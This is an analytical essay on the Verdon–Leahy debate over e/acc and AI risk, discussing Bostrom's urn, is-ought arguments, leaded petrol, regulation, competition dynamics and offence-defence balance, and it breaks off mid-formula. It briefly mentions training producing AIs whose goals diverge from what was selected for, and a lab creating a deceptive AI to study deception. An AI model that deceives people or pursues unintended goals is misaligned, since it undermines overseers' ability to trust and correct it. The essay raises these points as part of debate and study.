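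Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of the bomb. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if the American government closes every university physics department, the expelled students will try to guess the reason, and scientists abroad will make the discovery themselves. After a few cities are destroyed, governments ban glass and batteries and enforce the ban with constant surveillance and summary executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard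 to produce. Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world like the present one, in which:

- states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors
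- no dependable mechanism solves global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Even if only one adult in ten million would set off a home-made bomb, there would be several hundred such people in the world. Leahy had a similar worry about powerful technology in "the hands of random people". He told Clearer Thinking that he had come across nihilists on Twitter who were already trying to use AI systems to do as much harm as possible. He thought most of them were mentally ill and incapable of building an AGI, but a safety plan that assumed such people didn't exist would fail.

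Neither speaker uses Bostrom's image in the passages that listeners wrote down. A LessWrong commenter who sided with Leahy introduced it, with a black marble in place of the ball, and argued that the false vacuum, the dice and the fighter-jet blueprints were all versions of it. The listener who wrote the notes replied that this assumed the conclusion. Verdon could agree that nobody should build a black marble and still deny that AI is one.

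The listener was right about the logic, because the urn analogy can show why one disastrous invention would be enough to cause a catastrophe, but not that AI is that invention. That case has to come from Leahy's arguments about control. The commenter was right about Leahy, though, since the quoted passages show that AI was only one example of what worried him.

Bostrom's hypothesis is also weaker than Leahy's prediction. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade. He treats a version about extinction separately. He says it's an open question whether his hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He also says the hypothesis doesn't mean civilisation is doomed, because a later invention might close a vulnerability, or governments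 might contain it through far stronger policing and international control. Verdon fears that kind of power, and Bostrom's definitions give him some support. They count ideologies and designs for institutions as technologies, so a system of total control might be a black ball too.

### Nothing black so far

A more sceptical commenter on LessWrong thought Verdon's best argument was that technology has on the whole done good since the industrial revolution, that nobody has drawn a black marble, and that anyone who wants to stop drawing should first prove that there is one. Bostrom also believes that no human civilisation has destroyed itself with its own inventions, although he considers European ships and weapons something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. That example partly helps Verdon, because the victims were the people with less technology.

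What counts as a draw determines how reassuring the record is. If humanity has survived 300 draws that could have killed everyone, the risk per draw is probably below 1%, because a higher risk would leave less than a 5% chance of surviving them all. But inventions such as an improved plough could never have killed everyone, so they don't count as draws. If only five inventions so far have been powerful enough to count, a risk of up to about 45% per draw would still leave at least a 5% chance of survival. As with natural dangers, the record can also understate the risk, because people can only examine it if humanity has survived.

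Bostrom overstates his case when he says that humanity has "just been lucky". If the urn of possible inventions contains no black balls, meaning technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, humanity's survival so far did not depend on luck. The past can't settle whether the urn contains any, and Verdon and Leahy were arguing about whether future inventions will resemble past ones.

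A comment under *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, proposes a version of the urn image that suits the arithmetic better, in which some white balls lighten the ones still in the urn. The commenter's example is a century of medical progress, which has lowered the risk of a man-made pandemic. Drawing more balls then needn't end in disaster, as long as people favour the ones that reduce risk. The commenter noted that Bostrom had never said disaster was inevitable, but that readers might easily take the urn that way.

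### The Cold War near misses

As historical evidence, Leahy said that we "almost nuked ourselves twice during the Cold War" and that a single person prevented it each time. The transcript doesn't include their names, but he almost certainly meant Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. According to an officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but Arkhipov, a senior officer travelling with them, calmed him down. Other veterans have disputed parts of this account, so it isn't certain how close the captain came to firing.

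Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Five missiles seemed far too few for a surprise attack, and ground radar hadn't detected anything. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might not have retaliated even if he had reported the warning as genuine, so Leahy's phrase about a single person fits Arkhipov better than Petrov.

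The two episodes are good evidence that the risk can be high even when no catastrophe follows. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one would was 19%. They are weaker evidence for extinction, which even a full nuclear war might not have caused. The rest of the nuclear record is less bleak than Leahy implied. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the Cold War's peak, but Bostrom notes that only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which he partly credits to treaties and efforts to stop their spread. Imperfect institutions seem to have reduced the nuclear risk, though they had years to do it and the weapon was very hard to copy.

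### Whether Verdon would keep rolling forever

The listener who took notes thought the dice argument was a straw man because it assumed that the only alternative to Leahy's view was to keep going forever, whatever happened. The objection is fair in Verdon's case, given what he had conceded about bans and institutions. Leahy's argument doesn't describe a player who expects to stop one day or to change the die.

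Leahy's argument is strong against the slogan but less fair as a complaint about the movement. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate between Buterin and Verdon, describe e/acc as the view that progress should go forward as quickly as possible. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, would also accelerate, but more carefully, to avoid losing control or concentrating power. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", and the idea is close to choosing technologies that make the others safer. The force of Leahy's argument against Verdon's more careful position depends on what would persuade Verdon to slow down, which he and Leahy argued about near the end of their debate.

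### Risk tolerances

Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter on risk tolerances lasts two and a half minutes. The listener's notes list risk aversion among the subjects of the first hour but don't record what either man said about it. Risk aversion matters to the dice argument because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to roll.

Two people can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about how much risk of extinction is acceptable in building AGI. Someone who judges a gamble only by its average result, and thinks AGI would make the future twice as good, would accept any risk below 50%. Someone who thinks no improvement could make up for losing everyone might refuse even a 1% risk.

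Caring about growth doesn't commit anyone to the first attitude, however. Suppose a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. A gambler who stakes everything each time gains 20% a round on average, but has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. If he stakes a fifth of his money each time, it typically grows by about 2% a round and he is never wiped out. A fifth is the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth for this bet, according to a principle the mathematician John Kelly worked out in 1956. Even someone who wanted only growth should therefore refuse to stake everything. Leahy could have made this point without disputing any of Verdon's values.

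Humanity has no obvious way to risk only a fifth of itself on an invention that might kill everyone, but it can sometimes wait for better odds. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that the world's best physicists could probably work out how neural networks function in about ten years if they dropped their other work. If that cut the risk from 50% to 5%, even a gambler who considers only the average outcome should wait, unless the delay would reduce the future's value by nearly half.

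## Whether growth can define what is good

In the debate, Leahy attacked growth as a goal, though he could have accepted it as the only goal and still argued for caution, since even a gambler who cares only about money shouldn't stake all of it. For about 38 minutes, in chapters that Machine Learning Street Talk titled "Optimizing for growth vs value", "Is vs ought" and "Morality / value", the two men argued over whether "good" can simply mean whatever makes a civilisation grow. When Verdon appeared on the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host introduced e/acc as advocating rapid technological progress as the "ethically optimal course of action for humanity". A prediction about what people will do can't by itself support that claim about what they should do.

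Leahy's test case was false vacuum collapse. He first raised it as something somebody might invent, and an hour later as something that might count as good under Verdon's philosophy.

### A device that nobody should build

A false vacuum collapse would start as a tiny bubble of lower-energy space and grow at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Calculations based on the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our space may be unstable in this way, but the expected wait for a bubble is enormously longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows how to trigger one. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays had been colliding for billions of years at energies far above any accelerator's, apparently without triggering one.

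Leahy asked what people should do if somebody found a method anyway, and whether they should hide it. None of Verdon's usual safeguards would work here. He had told Fridman that whoever deploys a harmful AI should pay for the damage, but after a collapse there would be no court left to hear the claim and no competitors left to learn from the mistake. Publishing the method so that others could prepare a defence would only let more people use it. Anyone who agrees that the method should stay secret accepts that some knowledge shouldn't spread, even if openness is useful in general.

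The question is awkward for Leahy too. The people who kept the secret would have power over everyone else, which is the concentration of power that Verdon fears. Leahy had also said that he didn't trust today's institutions with very powerful technology, so by his own account there is no good candidate to guard the secret.

### Free energy, entropy and the rate of dissipation

The vacuum came up again about an hour and a half into the debate. Verdon reportedly said that e/acc aimed to maximise free energy, not entropy, and Leahy asked whether it should then favour a vacuum collapse.

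Whether growth can define what is good depends on what exactly Verdon wants to maximise. A litre of petrol holds about 33 million joules. Someone who wanted to maximise free energy would leave it unburnt, because burning it uses up free energy, and would want to put out the stars for the same reason. Someone who wanted to maximise entropy would want the petrol burnt but wouldn't care how, because it adds nearly the same entropy to its surroundings whether it drives a car or burns in a fireball. Someone who wanted to maximise the rate of dissipation would choose the fireball, because a car takes about ten minutes to burn a litre, a rate of about 55 kilowatts, while a five-second fireball reaches about 6,600 kilowatts.

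Entropy is an odd goal, because the universe will probably reach maximum entropy without our help, in the state physicists call heat death. Maximizing the rate of dissipation instead avoids this problem, but the goal must then specify a time period. An action that raises the rate today can lower the average rate over a thousand years, and adding up dissipation over all time amounts to counting entropy again.

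Verdon's earlier writing mostly supports using the rate at which free energy is turned into entropy as the measure of what is good. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord called it thermodynamically "more optimal" to have more entities doing this faster. But they also wanted to maintain "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", which this rate does not measure. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, a machine-generated transcript of an interview, Verdon used a different measure, progress "as measured in terms of the scope and scale of civilization".

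These measures give very different results. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much energy as all human industry uses, so human existence would hardly matter to someone who cared only about total dissipation. Per kilogram, a resting human gives off about 7,000 times as much heat as the Sun, but a mouse gives off even more.

### Whether a collapse would count as success

A collapse would fail as a way to accumulate free energy because nobody would survive to harness the energy it released. A commenter under the listener's notes had asked how anyone would do so.

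The bubble's effect on entropy is less clear. In 1977 the physicist Sidney Coleman calculated that all the energy a growing bubble releases goes into speeding up its wall, and that orderly motion isn't waste heat, at least until the wall hits something. Coleman and Frank De Luccia added gravity to the calculation in 1980 and found that if the space inside has negative energy, it collapses almost at once. The bubble would also destroy stars that still had fuel to burn, so it isn't certain to produce more entropy than leaving the stars alone. A collapse might satisfy someone who cared only about the rate of dissipation at the moment the bubble arrived, but measured by the scale of civilisation it would be the worst event possible.

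Leahy's question was therefore weaker as physics than it sounded, but this doesn't help Verdon much. The natural objection to a collapse is that it would kill everyone, and he surely wouldn't object instead that it dissipated too little. Anyone who objects to the deaths cares about living things for their own sake and treats dissipation, at most, as a rough sign that they are doing well.

Another commenter thought Leahy had debated badly but still considered this question fair. The commenter had a point, because the formula in the Crooks theorem has no term for reasonable exceptions. Most people who say they value growth leave room for exceptions without listing them, but someone who claims to have derived his goal from an equation can't add them afterwards.

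### Why people like friendship

In the first hour, Verdon had asked how Leahy's values could be anything other than growth. According to the listener's paraphrase, Leahy said he liked puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why Leahy liked friendship, then answered that evolution had hard-coded it in humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing "is" and "ought".

The listener thought Leahy was wrong, because explaining where a preference comes from doesn't confuse anything. That is true of the explanation by itself. But Verdon offered it in reply to a statement about values, and it bears on them only as part of an argument like this one:

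1. Leahy values friendship.
2. Humans value friendship because natural selection favoured ancestors who cooperated, and those ancestors multiplied.
3. So growth is what Leahy really values, or what he ought to value.

The conclusion is a reconstruction, since the paraphrase doesn't include one. It doesn't follow, because both premises are factual claims, one about Leahy and one about his ancestors, and Verdon didn't supply a premise about what people ought to do. In 1740 Hume complained about writers who moved from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step.

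People do not always want what their desires evolved to bring about. They like sweet things because sugar used to be a scarce source of energy, yet they happily drink diet cola, and they use contraception on purpose. Verdon could have argued that people really do want those evolved outcomes, but Leahy also had professional reasons to reject that premise. AI safety researchers often cite contraception as a warning that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, and they fear that training an AI could do the same.

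Verdon could have said instead that people *ought* to want whatever their desires evolved to bring about. The argument is then valid, but the premise is hard to accept. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered a sperm donor to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children, and by this rule he has lived better than almost anyone alive. The rule would also endorse revenge and suspicion of strangers, which natural selection probably favoured. It would not lead to Verdon's conclusion either, because natural selection favours genes that leave copies, which is different from favouring a civilisation that uses more energy. The Amish refuse much of modern technology, yet their numbers have grown from about 6,000 in 1900 to about 400,000. Verdon could reply that a richer society protects them, but that is an argument about defence, not evolved desires.

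The founding notes contain a broader premise, that people should follow the "will of the universe". In a reply to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a reader described a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe evidently wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The comparison is rude but fair, since tumours are also a natural tendency. Some e/acc supporters reportedly answer that fighting the universe is pointless because the universe will win. If so, it doesn't need a movement to help it. Nor does certain defeat make resistance pointless, since medicine is worthwhile even though everyone eventually dies.

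A much more modest premise is that friendship depends on growth. Verdon told Fridman that people cooperate more when the economy is growing. If he is right, anyone who likes friendship has a reason to want growth. Leahy could accept this, but it supports growth only as far as growth helps friendship.

Verdon may have meant, more subtly, that Leahy's liking for friendship has no moral authority because evolution fully explains it. If that argument is sound, it applies to every human preference, including Verdon's own preference for growth.

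### What Hume leaves standing

The is-ought gap rules out Verdon's appeal to physics, but Hume doesn't settle the dispute in Leahy's favour. He thought that morality began with human feelings, so he would have let Leahy start from the fact that he liked friendship. But he also wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. If Verdon simply preferred growth to everything else, the two men would just want different things, and Leahy could call Verdon's preference monstrous but couldn't refute it by logic.

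According to the topics that Machine Learning Street Talk listed for its interviews with Leahy from the day of the debate, he distinguished epistemological, decision-theoretic and aesthetic aspects of morality, with a reference to Hume. Applied to friendship, these would be where people's liking for their friends comes from, how to keep those friends safe and fed, and whether friendship is worth having. Evolution explains where the liking comes from, and growth may well be a good way to keep people fed, but neither establishes what Leahy should like.

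The same list includes Leahy's view of life as a process that "rides entropy". The phrase suggests that he accepted much of Verdon's physics but thought life could depend on entropy without having to promote it.

Verdon had personal reasons for wanting more from physics than this. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, he described how physicists can reason themselves into nihilism by concluding that nothing has a point because the universe may end in heat death. He said that understanding the forces behind life and intelligence got him out of it. But the argument for nihilism has the same gap as the argument about friendship, because a fact about the end of the universe doesn't make a friend worthless now. Verdon replaced a depressing conclusion with a cheerful one, but he didn't have to draw either from physics.

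### Nick Land's answer

Nick Land, the philosopher of the older accelerationism, has become fashionable in the technology industry. In *Monitoring the Situation #3*, an episode of a venture capital firm's podcast, Dell, Boyle and colleagues (2025) call him Silicon Valley's "favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher", after the anti-democratic school of thought he helped to found. Land accepts the consequences of treating growth as all that matters. In a 1994 essay he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and he didn't mean it as a warning. He described capital as an intelligence that builds itself out of human beings and will eventually have no use for them.

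In 2013 Land argued for this view by claiming that nature has only ever produced final values when something valued as a means grew beyond its original purpose, and that any mind which uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will beat minds that serve other ends. This is a stronger version of the argument about friendship, since Land can grant that friendship began as a means to something else. But if means can become ends, friendship has already become one, and it remains one despite its origin. Even if Land is right about which minds will win, that wouldn't show that their victory was good.

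During the debate, Leahy apparently called Verdon a "Fisher-Price Nick Land", after the toy maker. A commenter who recalled the remark took it to mean that Verdon hadn't followed his own view as far as Land had. The remark is partly unfair. Verdon and Land both welcome successors that aren't biological, but Verdon wants them to be conscious, a condition Land didn't set. If unconscious machines turned out to grow faster than conscious ones, which Verdon denies, he would have to choose between growth and consciousness.

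### Pushing a goal to its limit

The listener complained that Leahy's method could discredit anybody. Leahy got Verdon to state a goal, took it to its extreme, and found the result monstrous. The listener argued that, by the same method, people who like puppies should let everyone starve because they would be too busy cuddling puppies to grow food, and people who want to stop AI should want humanity to go extinct because that would stop it.

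A commenter replied that stopping AI was never a final goal, meaning something wanted for its own sake. Leahy wants AI progress to stop as an instrumental goal, so that people stay alive, and killing them would defeat the purpose. The commenter added that even Bostrom, whom they described as seeing the need for a halt now, thinks stopping AI forever would be a tragedy. On this reading, Verdon had defined "good" as growth, which leaves no other value to limit it.

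The reply addresses the AI example but not the puppy example. Leahy presumably likes puppies for their own sake, yet he wouldn't starve for them, because he wants several things and wants each one less urgently the more of it he has. Suppose a town divides 100 hours a week between work and friends, and its score is twice the square root of its working hours plus the square root of its hours with friends. Although work has twice the weight, the best split is 80 hours of work and 20 with friends, which scores about 22.4, compared with 20 for working all 100 hours.

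The result changes if an hour of an activity is worth the same no matter how many hours people have already spent on it. If every hour of work is worth 1.01 points and every hour with friends is worth 1, the town scores highest when its people spend no time with friends.

Leahy's test is therefore fair to someone who has a single final goal, or who wants the next unit of something as much as the first. That includes many people outside e/acc. Someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure would have to welcome a universe full of contentedly drugged rats, and one defender of Verdon's views pointed out that some utilitarian effective altruists are in much the same position. The test is unfair to an ordinary person who says that growth is good and expects the listener to understand that other things are good too.

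### Goodhart's law

The commenter who defended Leahy's method also appealed to Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control. People usually quote a later version, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A measure can track something closely over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Taller people are on average better at basketball, but a coach who chose players by height alone would have picked Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk.

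Verdon favours the Kardashev scale, which measures energy use. Energy use has risen over the past two centuries along with longer lives and less hunger, but it would work badly as a target. A government could raise its score by running electric heaters in empty fields, and Britain's falling energy use would count as a failure.

Energy use on a planet can also grow too high. In the usual modern version of the Kardashev scale, a civilisation reaches the first level at about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 500 times what humanity uses now. At 2% growth a year, that would take a little over 300 years. If the energy came from nuclear fusion on Earth, the waste heat would be about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly five times the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Verdon wants humanity to move into space anyway, which would help. But people would have to notice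 that using more energy no longer improved their welfare, and care more about their welfare than about energy use.

Goodhart's law applies only to measures that stand in for something else. If growth is Verdon's only final goal, it isn't a stand-in, so the law doesn't apply. The commenter's appeal to the law assumes that Verdon also cares about other things.

### Verdon's admission

Mowshowitz reported, without quoting Verdon, that he briefly admitted to caring about other things for their own sake. This report deserves some trust because it fits poorly with Mowshowitz's claim two months earlier that Verdon would be content with human extinction. Mowshowitz also thought Verdon kept changing his position on whether he valued civilisation for itself, so the admission may not have been Verdon's settled view.

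If Verdon meant it, he can reject both a false vacuum collapse and Land's future, because each would destroy things he cares about. But he can no longer say that thermodynamics defines what is good. He has to decide how much growth to give up for those other things, and he can't work that out from the Crooks theorem. His position becomes the more ordinary one that growth usually serves people well. Average life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, which strongly supports this view, but Verdon still needs some way to recognise the exceptions.

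The admission also deprives Leahy of his easiest argument, that growth would be monstrous as the only goal, because it doesn't work against someone who has other goals. Leahy has to show that AI is one of the exceptions, where more growth would stop serving people and they wouldn't notice in time. He also has to weigh his own values against each other. If AI would speed up medical research, delaying it would mean that some people die before cures that could have saved them arrive, and Leahy can't work out how many years of delay would be worth it just from liking puppies, happiness and friendship.

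## Whether competition or control keeps people safe

If growth usually but not always serves people well, somebody has to spot the exceptions and act on them. Verdon and Leahy disagreed about who that should be. By Machine Learning Street Talk's chapter times, they spent almost 80 minutes on the question, discussing leaded petrol, war and fighter jets before a 36-minute chapter on institutions and regulation, the longest in the debate. Verdon trusts rivals to keep each other in check and fears any authority above them. Leahy thinks rivalry is useful only within limits, which somebody must be strong enough to enforce. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* had already said that the two camps differ mainly over whether markets, left alone, make technology serve people.

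### Rivals as a safeguard

Verdon discussed the subject again on 4 February 2024, the day after the debate came out, in a live audio conversation on X. AlphaGrowth's automatic transcript doesn't label the speakers, but Verdon does most of the talking in the first part and is easy to recognise. He said that people already live alongside things cleverer than any one of them. His example was Apple's new headset, which nobody could design alone but a large company can, and he said trade gives the company a reason to get along with everybody else. He saw no need to hand AI to a central authority, since people had managed to live with corporations.

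Verdon repeated his call for open models that keep the gap in AI power small, because people with their own AI could resist attempts to steer their thinking. For the same reason, he opposed making owners register their graphics processors like guns and putting government back doors in chips.

Verdon complained that big companies help write the rules, which economists call regulatory capture. Regulators have to learn about an industry largely from the people in it, and the biggest companies can spare the most people to explain it. His point that small rivals can't afford to comply holds best for rules that cost the same whatever a company's size. If complying costs $5 million a year, a company with sales of $100 billion spends 0.005% of its sales on it, while a start-up with sales of $10 million spends half. Verdon also said the large AI companies were paying AI safety thinkers to bring this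 about, but he offered no evidence.

His most unusual argument was that safety research can be more dangerous than the market. No company would look for a deadly virus, he said, because nobody would buy one, but scientists who want to prevent pandemics might make one to study it. He treated it as established that such research accidentally caused COVID-19, which nobody has proved. The argument doesn't depend on that example, since a laboratory that trains an AI to deceive people in order to study deception ends up with a deceptive AI. But companies also look for dangerous things when they have a buyer, such as an army.

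### Leaded petrol

The listener took no notes on the eight-minute chapter about leaded petrol, but its history is a fair test of both men's views.

Early car engines often "knocked": some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, which wasted power and damaged the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead prevented this. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and scientists warned the US Public Health Service about the additive before the first sale in February 1923. Ethanol also stopped knocking, but refiners needed far more of it per gallon and no company could patent it.

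In October 1924, five workers who handled the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. Midgley, who had himself needed time off to recover from lead poisoning, washed his hands in the liquid in front of reporters to persuade them it was safe. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while the Surgeon General consulted experts. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through whole cities. A committee examined about 250 garage workers and drivers, found no good grounds for a ban, and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926.

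Industry then paid for most of that research for about forty years. Its chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, held that nobody should restrict the additive until somebody had proved it harmful to the public. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as was natural. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to cut lead in 1973, and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, fought the order in court and lost in 1976. Catalytic converters also mattered, because lead ruins them and most new American cars had them from 1975. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and the last country, Algeria, stopped selling it in 2021. Americans' average blood lead level fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

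Verdon argues that the market removes harmful AI because nobody will pay for it, but drivers paid for leaded petrol for decades. Their engines ran more smoothly, and the harm fell mostly on children who breathed the fumes. Each child lost too little intelligence for a parent to notice. A refiner who left the lead out would have had to charge more or sell a worse fuel. Another speaker in the AlphaGrowth conversation, discussing carbon, argued that some environmental rules suit a free market because they only make people pay for the harm they do to others. That argument applies even better to lead.

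The history also supports much of what Verdon says about regulators. American officials looked into leaded petrol in 1925, allowed it, and then relied on its makers' research for a generation. The United States banned it 73 years after it first went on sale. The variety Verdon values also helped, since Japan had largely stopped using lead in petrol by the early 1980s and so showed other countries that cars could run without it. Leahy can reply that lead did its damage slowly enough for people to correct the mistake after fifty years, whereas he worries about inventions that don't allow such a correction.

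### Limits that somebody enforces

Leahy made his general point with an example about violence, which Verdon later portrayed as a call for violence. In the example, two men in a studio settle their differences with words because each has given up the option of shooting the other, and police and courts would deal with anyone who went back on that. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in its territory. Without such a body, people would still compete, but they would win by violence rather than argument. Mowshowitz considered this just the ordinary idea of a social contract.

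Leahy had spoken about this with some wonder in 2023, when he debated the hacker George Hotz on the same programme. He described a video in which a politician screamed in a colleague's face in parliament and nobody threw a punch, whereas two male chimpanzees from rival groups would have fought. He thought people underrated how much cooperation this restraint took.

The argument also applies to companies. Suppose two AI companies can each spend a year testing a new system or release it immediately. The table gives one company's profit in billions of dollars.

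| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 2 |

The company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both rush and earn 2, although they would each have earned 3 if both had tested. Neither can fix this alone, but a fine of more than $2 billion for rushing would, because each company would then earn more by testing, whatever the other did. The companies might welcome the fine. The economist Thomas Schelling made a similar point about ice hockey. Players went without helmets to avoid giving opponents an edge, even though many would have liked a rule that made everyone wear one. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for new players.

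The fine works only if inspectors can tell who rushed. If they catch half the offenders, the fine has to exceed $4 billion, and if they catch nobody, no fine is large enough. Limits on competition therefore need inspectors who can look inside companies and possibly data centres. Verdon objects to that kind of inspection, and he has a point that inspectors who can see everything can misuse what they see.

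He didn't reject Leahy's premise, however. In the conversation on X he compared the law to software and violence to the hardware it runs on. He said that countries in civil war couldn't have working markets, because their courts had no reliable force behind them. He objected to a government holding the monopoly "completely exclusively", which he thought invited oppression. He defended the Second Amendment, the American right to bear arms, on the grounds that armed citizens needn't be able to beat an army to be a nuisance to a corrupt government. He didn't want "total zero top down control" either, but he wanted any controls to be "super light touch". He gave the example of the central bank, which changes a single interest rate and can still throw markets into confusion.

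Both men's views have some historical support. Historians estimate that killings were at least ten times as common in medieval England as they are today, and many of them attribute the decline partly to stronger courts and policing. But in the twentieth century, governments with a firm monopoly on force, notably in the Soviet Union and China, caused the deaths of tens of millions of their own people. When Verdon defended people's freedom to choose how they live, Leahy answered, in the listener's paraphrase, that libertarians are like house cats, dependent on a system they neither understand nor appreciate. But people who depend on a government can still have good reasons to fear it.

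Verdon's comparison with guns also has a limit. Private rifles can trouble a bad government without endangering a whole country, but no state lets its citizens keep nerve gas, because a single owner could kill thousands. Whether private AI is more like rifles or nerve gas depends on what the AI can do, and the two men disagreed about that.

### Competition between countries

Leahy's argument has a gap when applied to competition between countries, because no state has authority over all the others. The chapter on war and global competition lasted less than three and a half minutes. The listener noted that Verdon raised geopolitics but didn't record what he said about it. The usual argument is that a country that restrains its AI companies will fall behind one that doesn't. The table works the same way for countries as for companies, except that no authority can collect the fine.

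Governments have tried to fill the gap with treaties. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous part of the atomic industry. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The plan failed because the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and distrusted the inspections. The Soviets tested their own bomb three years later. The plan is the closest precedent for strict international control of AI, and its failure supports Verdon's position.

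A better example for Leahy also involves Midgley, who led the development of the first chlorofluorocarbon refrigerant, one of a family of gases that damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases. Members restrict trade with countries that stay outside, so countries have a reason to join even without a world police force. But manufacturers could find substitutes for the gases, and nobody expected the gases to win a war, as people have expected of both the bomb and AI.

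### The F-16 questions

Leahy asked Verdon whether the blueprints of the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, meaning free for anyone to download. According to the listener, Leahy repeatedly demanded an answer, then said he had only been probing Verdon's intuition. Next, he asked whether an AI that could design an F-16 should be open source.

Anyone who opposes releasing the blueprints accepts that some knowledge should stay secret, as with the vacuum device, and that a government may punish people who leak it. The United States already punishes such leaks under its arms export rules. Accepting these limits is a real concession for someone who defends openness on principle, because he then has to argue each case on its dangers.

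Saying yes to the blueprints is more reasonable than it sounds, because a person who has them still needs special alloys, an engine factory and tens of millions of dollars per aircraft. Iran bought 79 F-14s, a similar American jet, before its revolution in 1979. It had the manuals and American-trained crews, but it struggled to keep even part of the fleet flying after the United States cut off spare parts. Anyone who says yes because the jet is hard to build has to say no when something is easy to build. Saying yes because governments shouldn't have better weapons than citizens means giving up the monopoly on force altogether.

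It is harder to defend opposing the open release of the jet's blueprints while supporting the open release of an AI that can design the jet. Such an AI would give the blueprints to anyone who asked, and could also redesign the jet around parts they can get. Someone who holds both positions needs to point to a difference between the two. One difference is that blueprints are good for little besides building jets, while the AI could also design bridges and ambulances. That is true, but relying on it means weighing benefits against dangers, which is what Leahy wanted Verdon to do. Another is that the same AI would design missiles to shoot the jet down. Relying on that means claiming that open AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

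Saying no to both also has drawbacks. It would restrict a general tool because of one of its uses. A rule against AIs that can design fighter jets, for example, would probably also cover AIs that can design airliners. Someone would also have to decide how capable an AI is allowed to be.

Leahy later explained that he asked such questions to find the crux of a dispute, a point where changing someone's mind would change their conclusion. If someone would publish a dangerous AI even after agreeing that it was dangerous, there's no use arguing about the danger. A commenter who took Leahy's side still thought, rightly, that the F-16 was a poor example. Hardly anybody could build one, so a person's answer shows their principles but little about the risk.

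### Offence and defence

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper. Encryption favours the defender, because adding one bit to a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key and adds almost none for the defender. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, because nobody has a reliable shield against a large attack. Hotz had used both examples against Leahy in 2023, and admitted that the balance for AI was unclear.

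A commenter under the listener's notes gave two more examples. One person can buy a machine gun, but a large government can have a hundred for every one that person owns, so the gun doesn't threaten the state. A virus might, if it spread for a long time before it killed. Making genetic material is cheap, while nursing a single patient takes a lot of labour. The commenter doubted that such a virus would stay deadly, because evolution would tend to remove the part that kills. Timing is a related problem. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only in December, after large trials. An attacker doesn't run trials, so AI that speeds up design for both sides could help the attacker more, unless defenders also speed up testing and manufacture.

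With software, the balance can shift as the tools improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender use the same AI to look for them. Each finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender repairs every flaw he finds before anybody exploits it. The attacker can use only the flaws that he finds and the defender misses, and on average there are

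100 × p × (1 − p)

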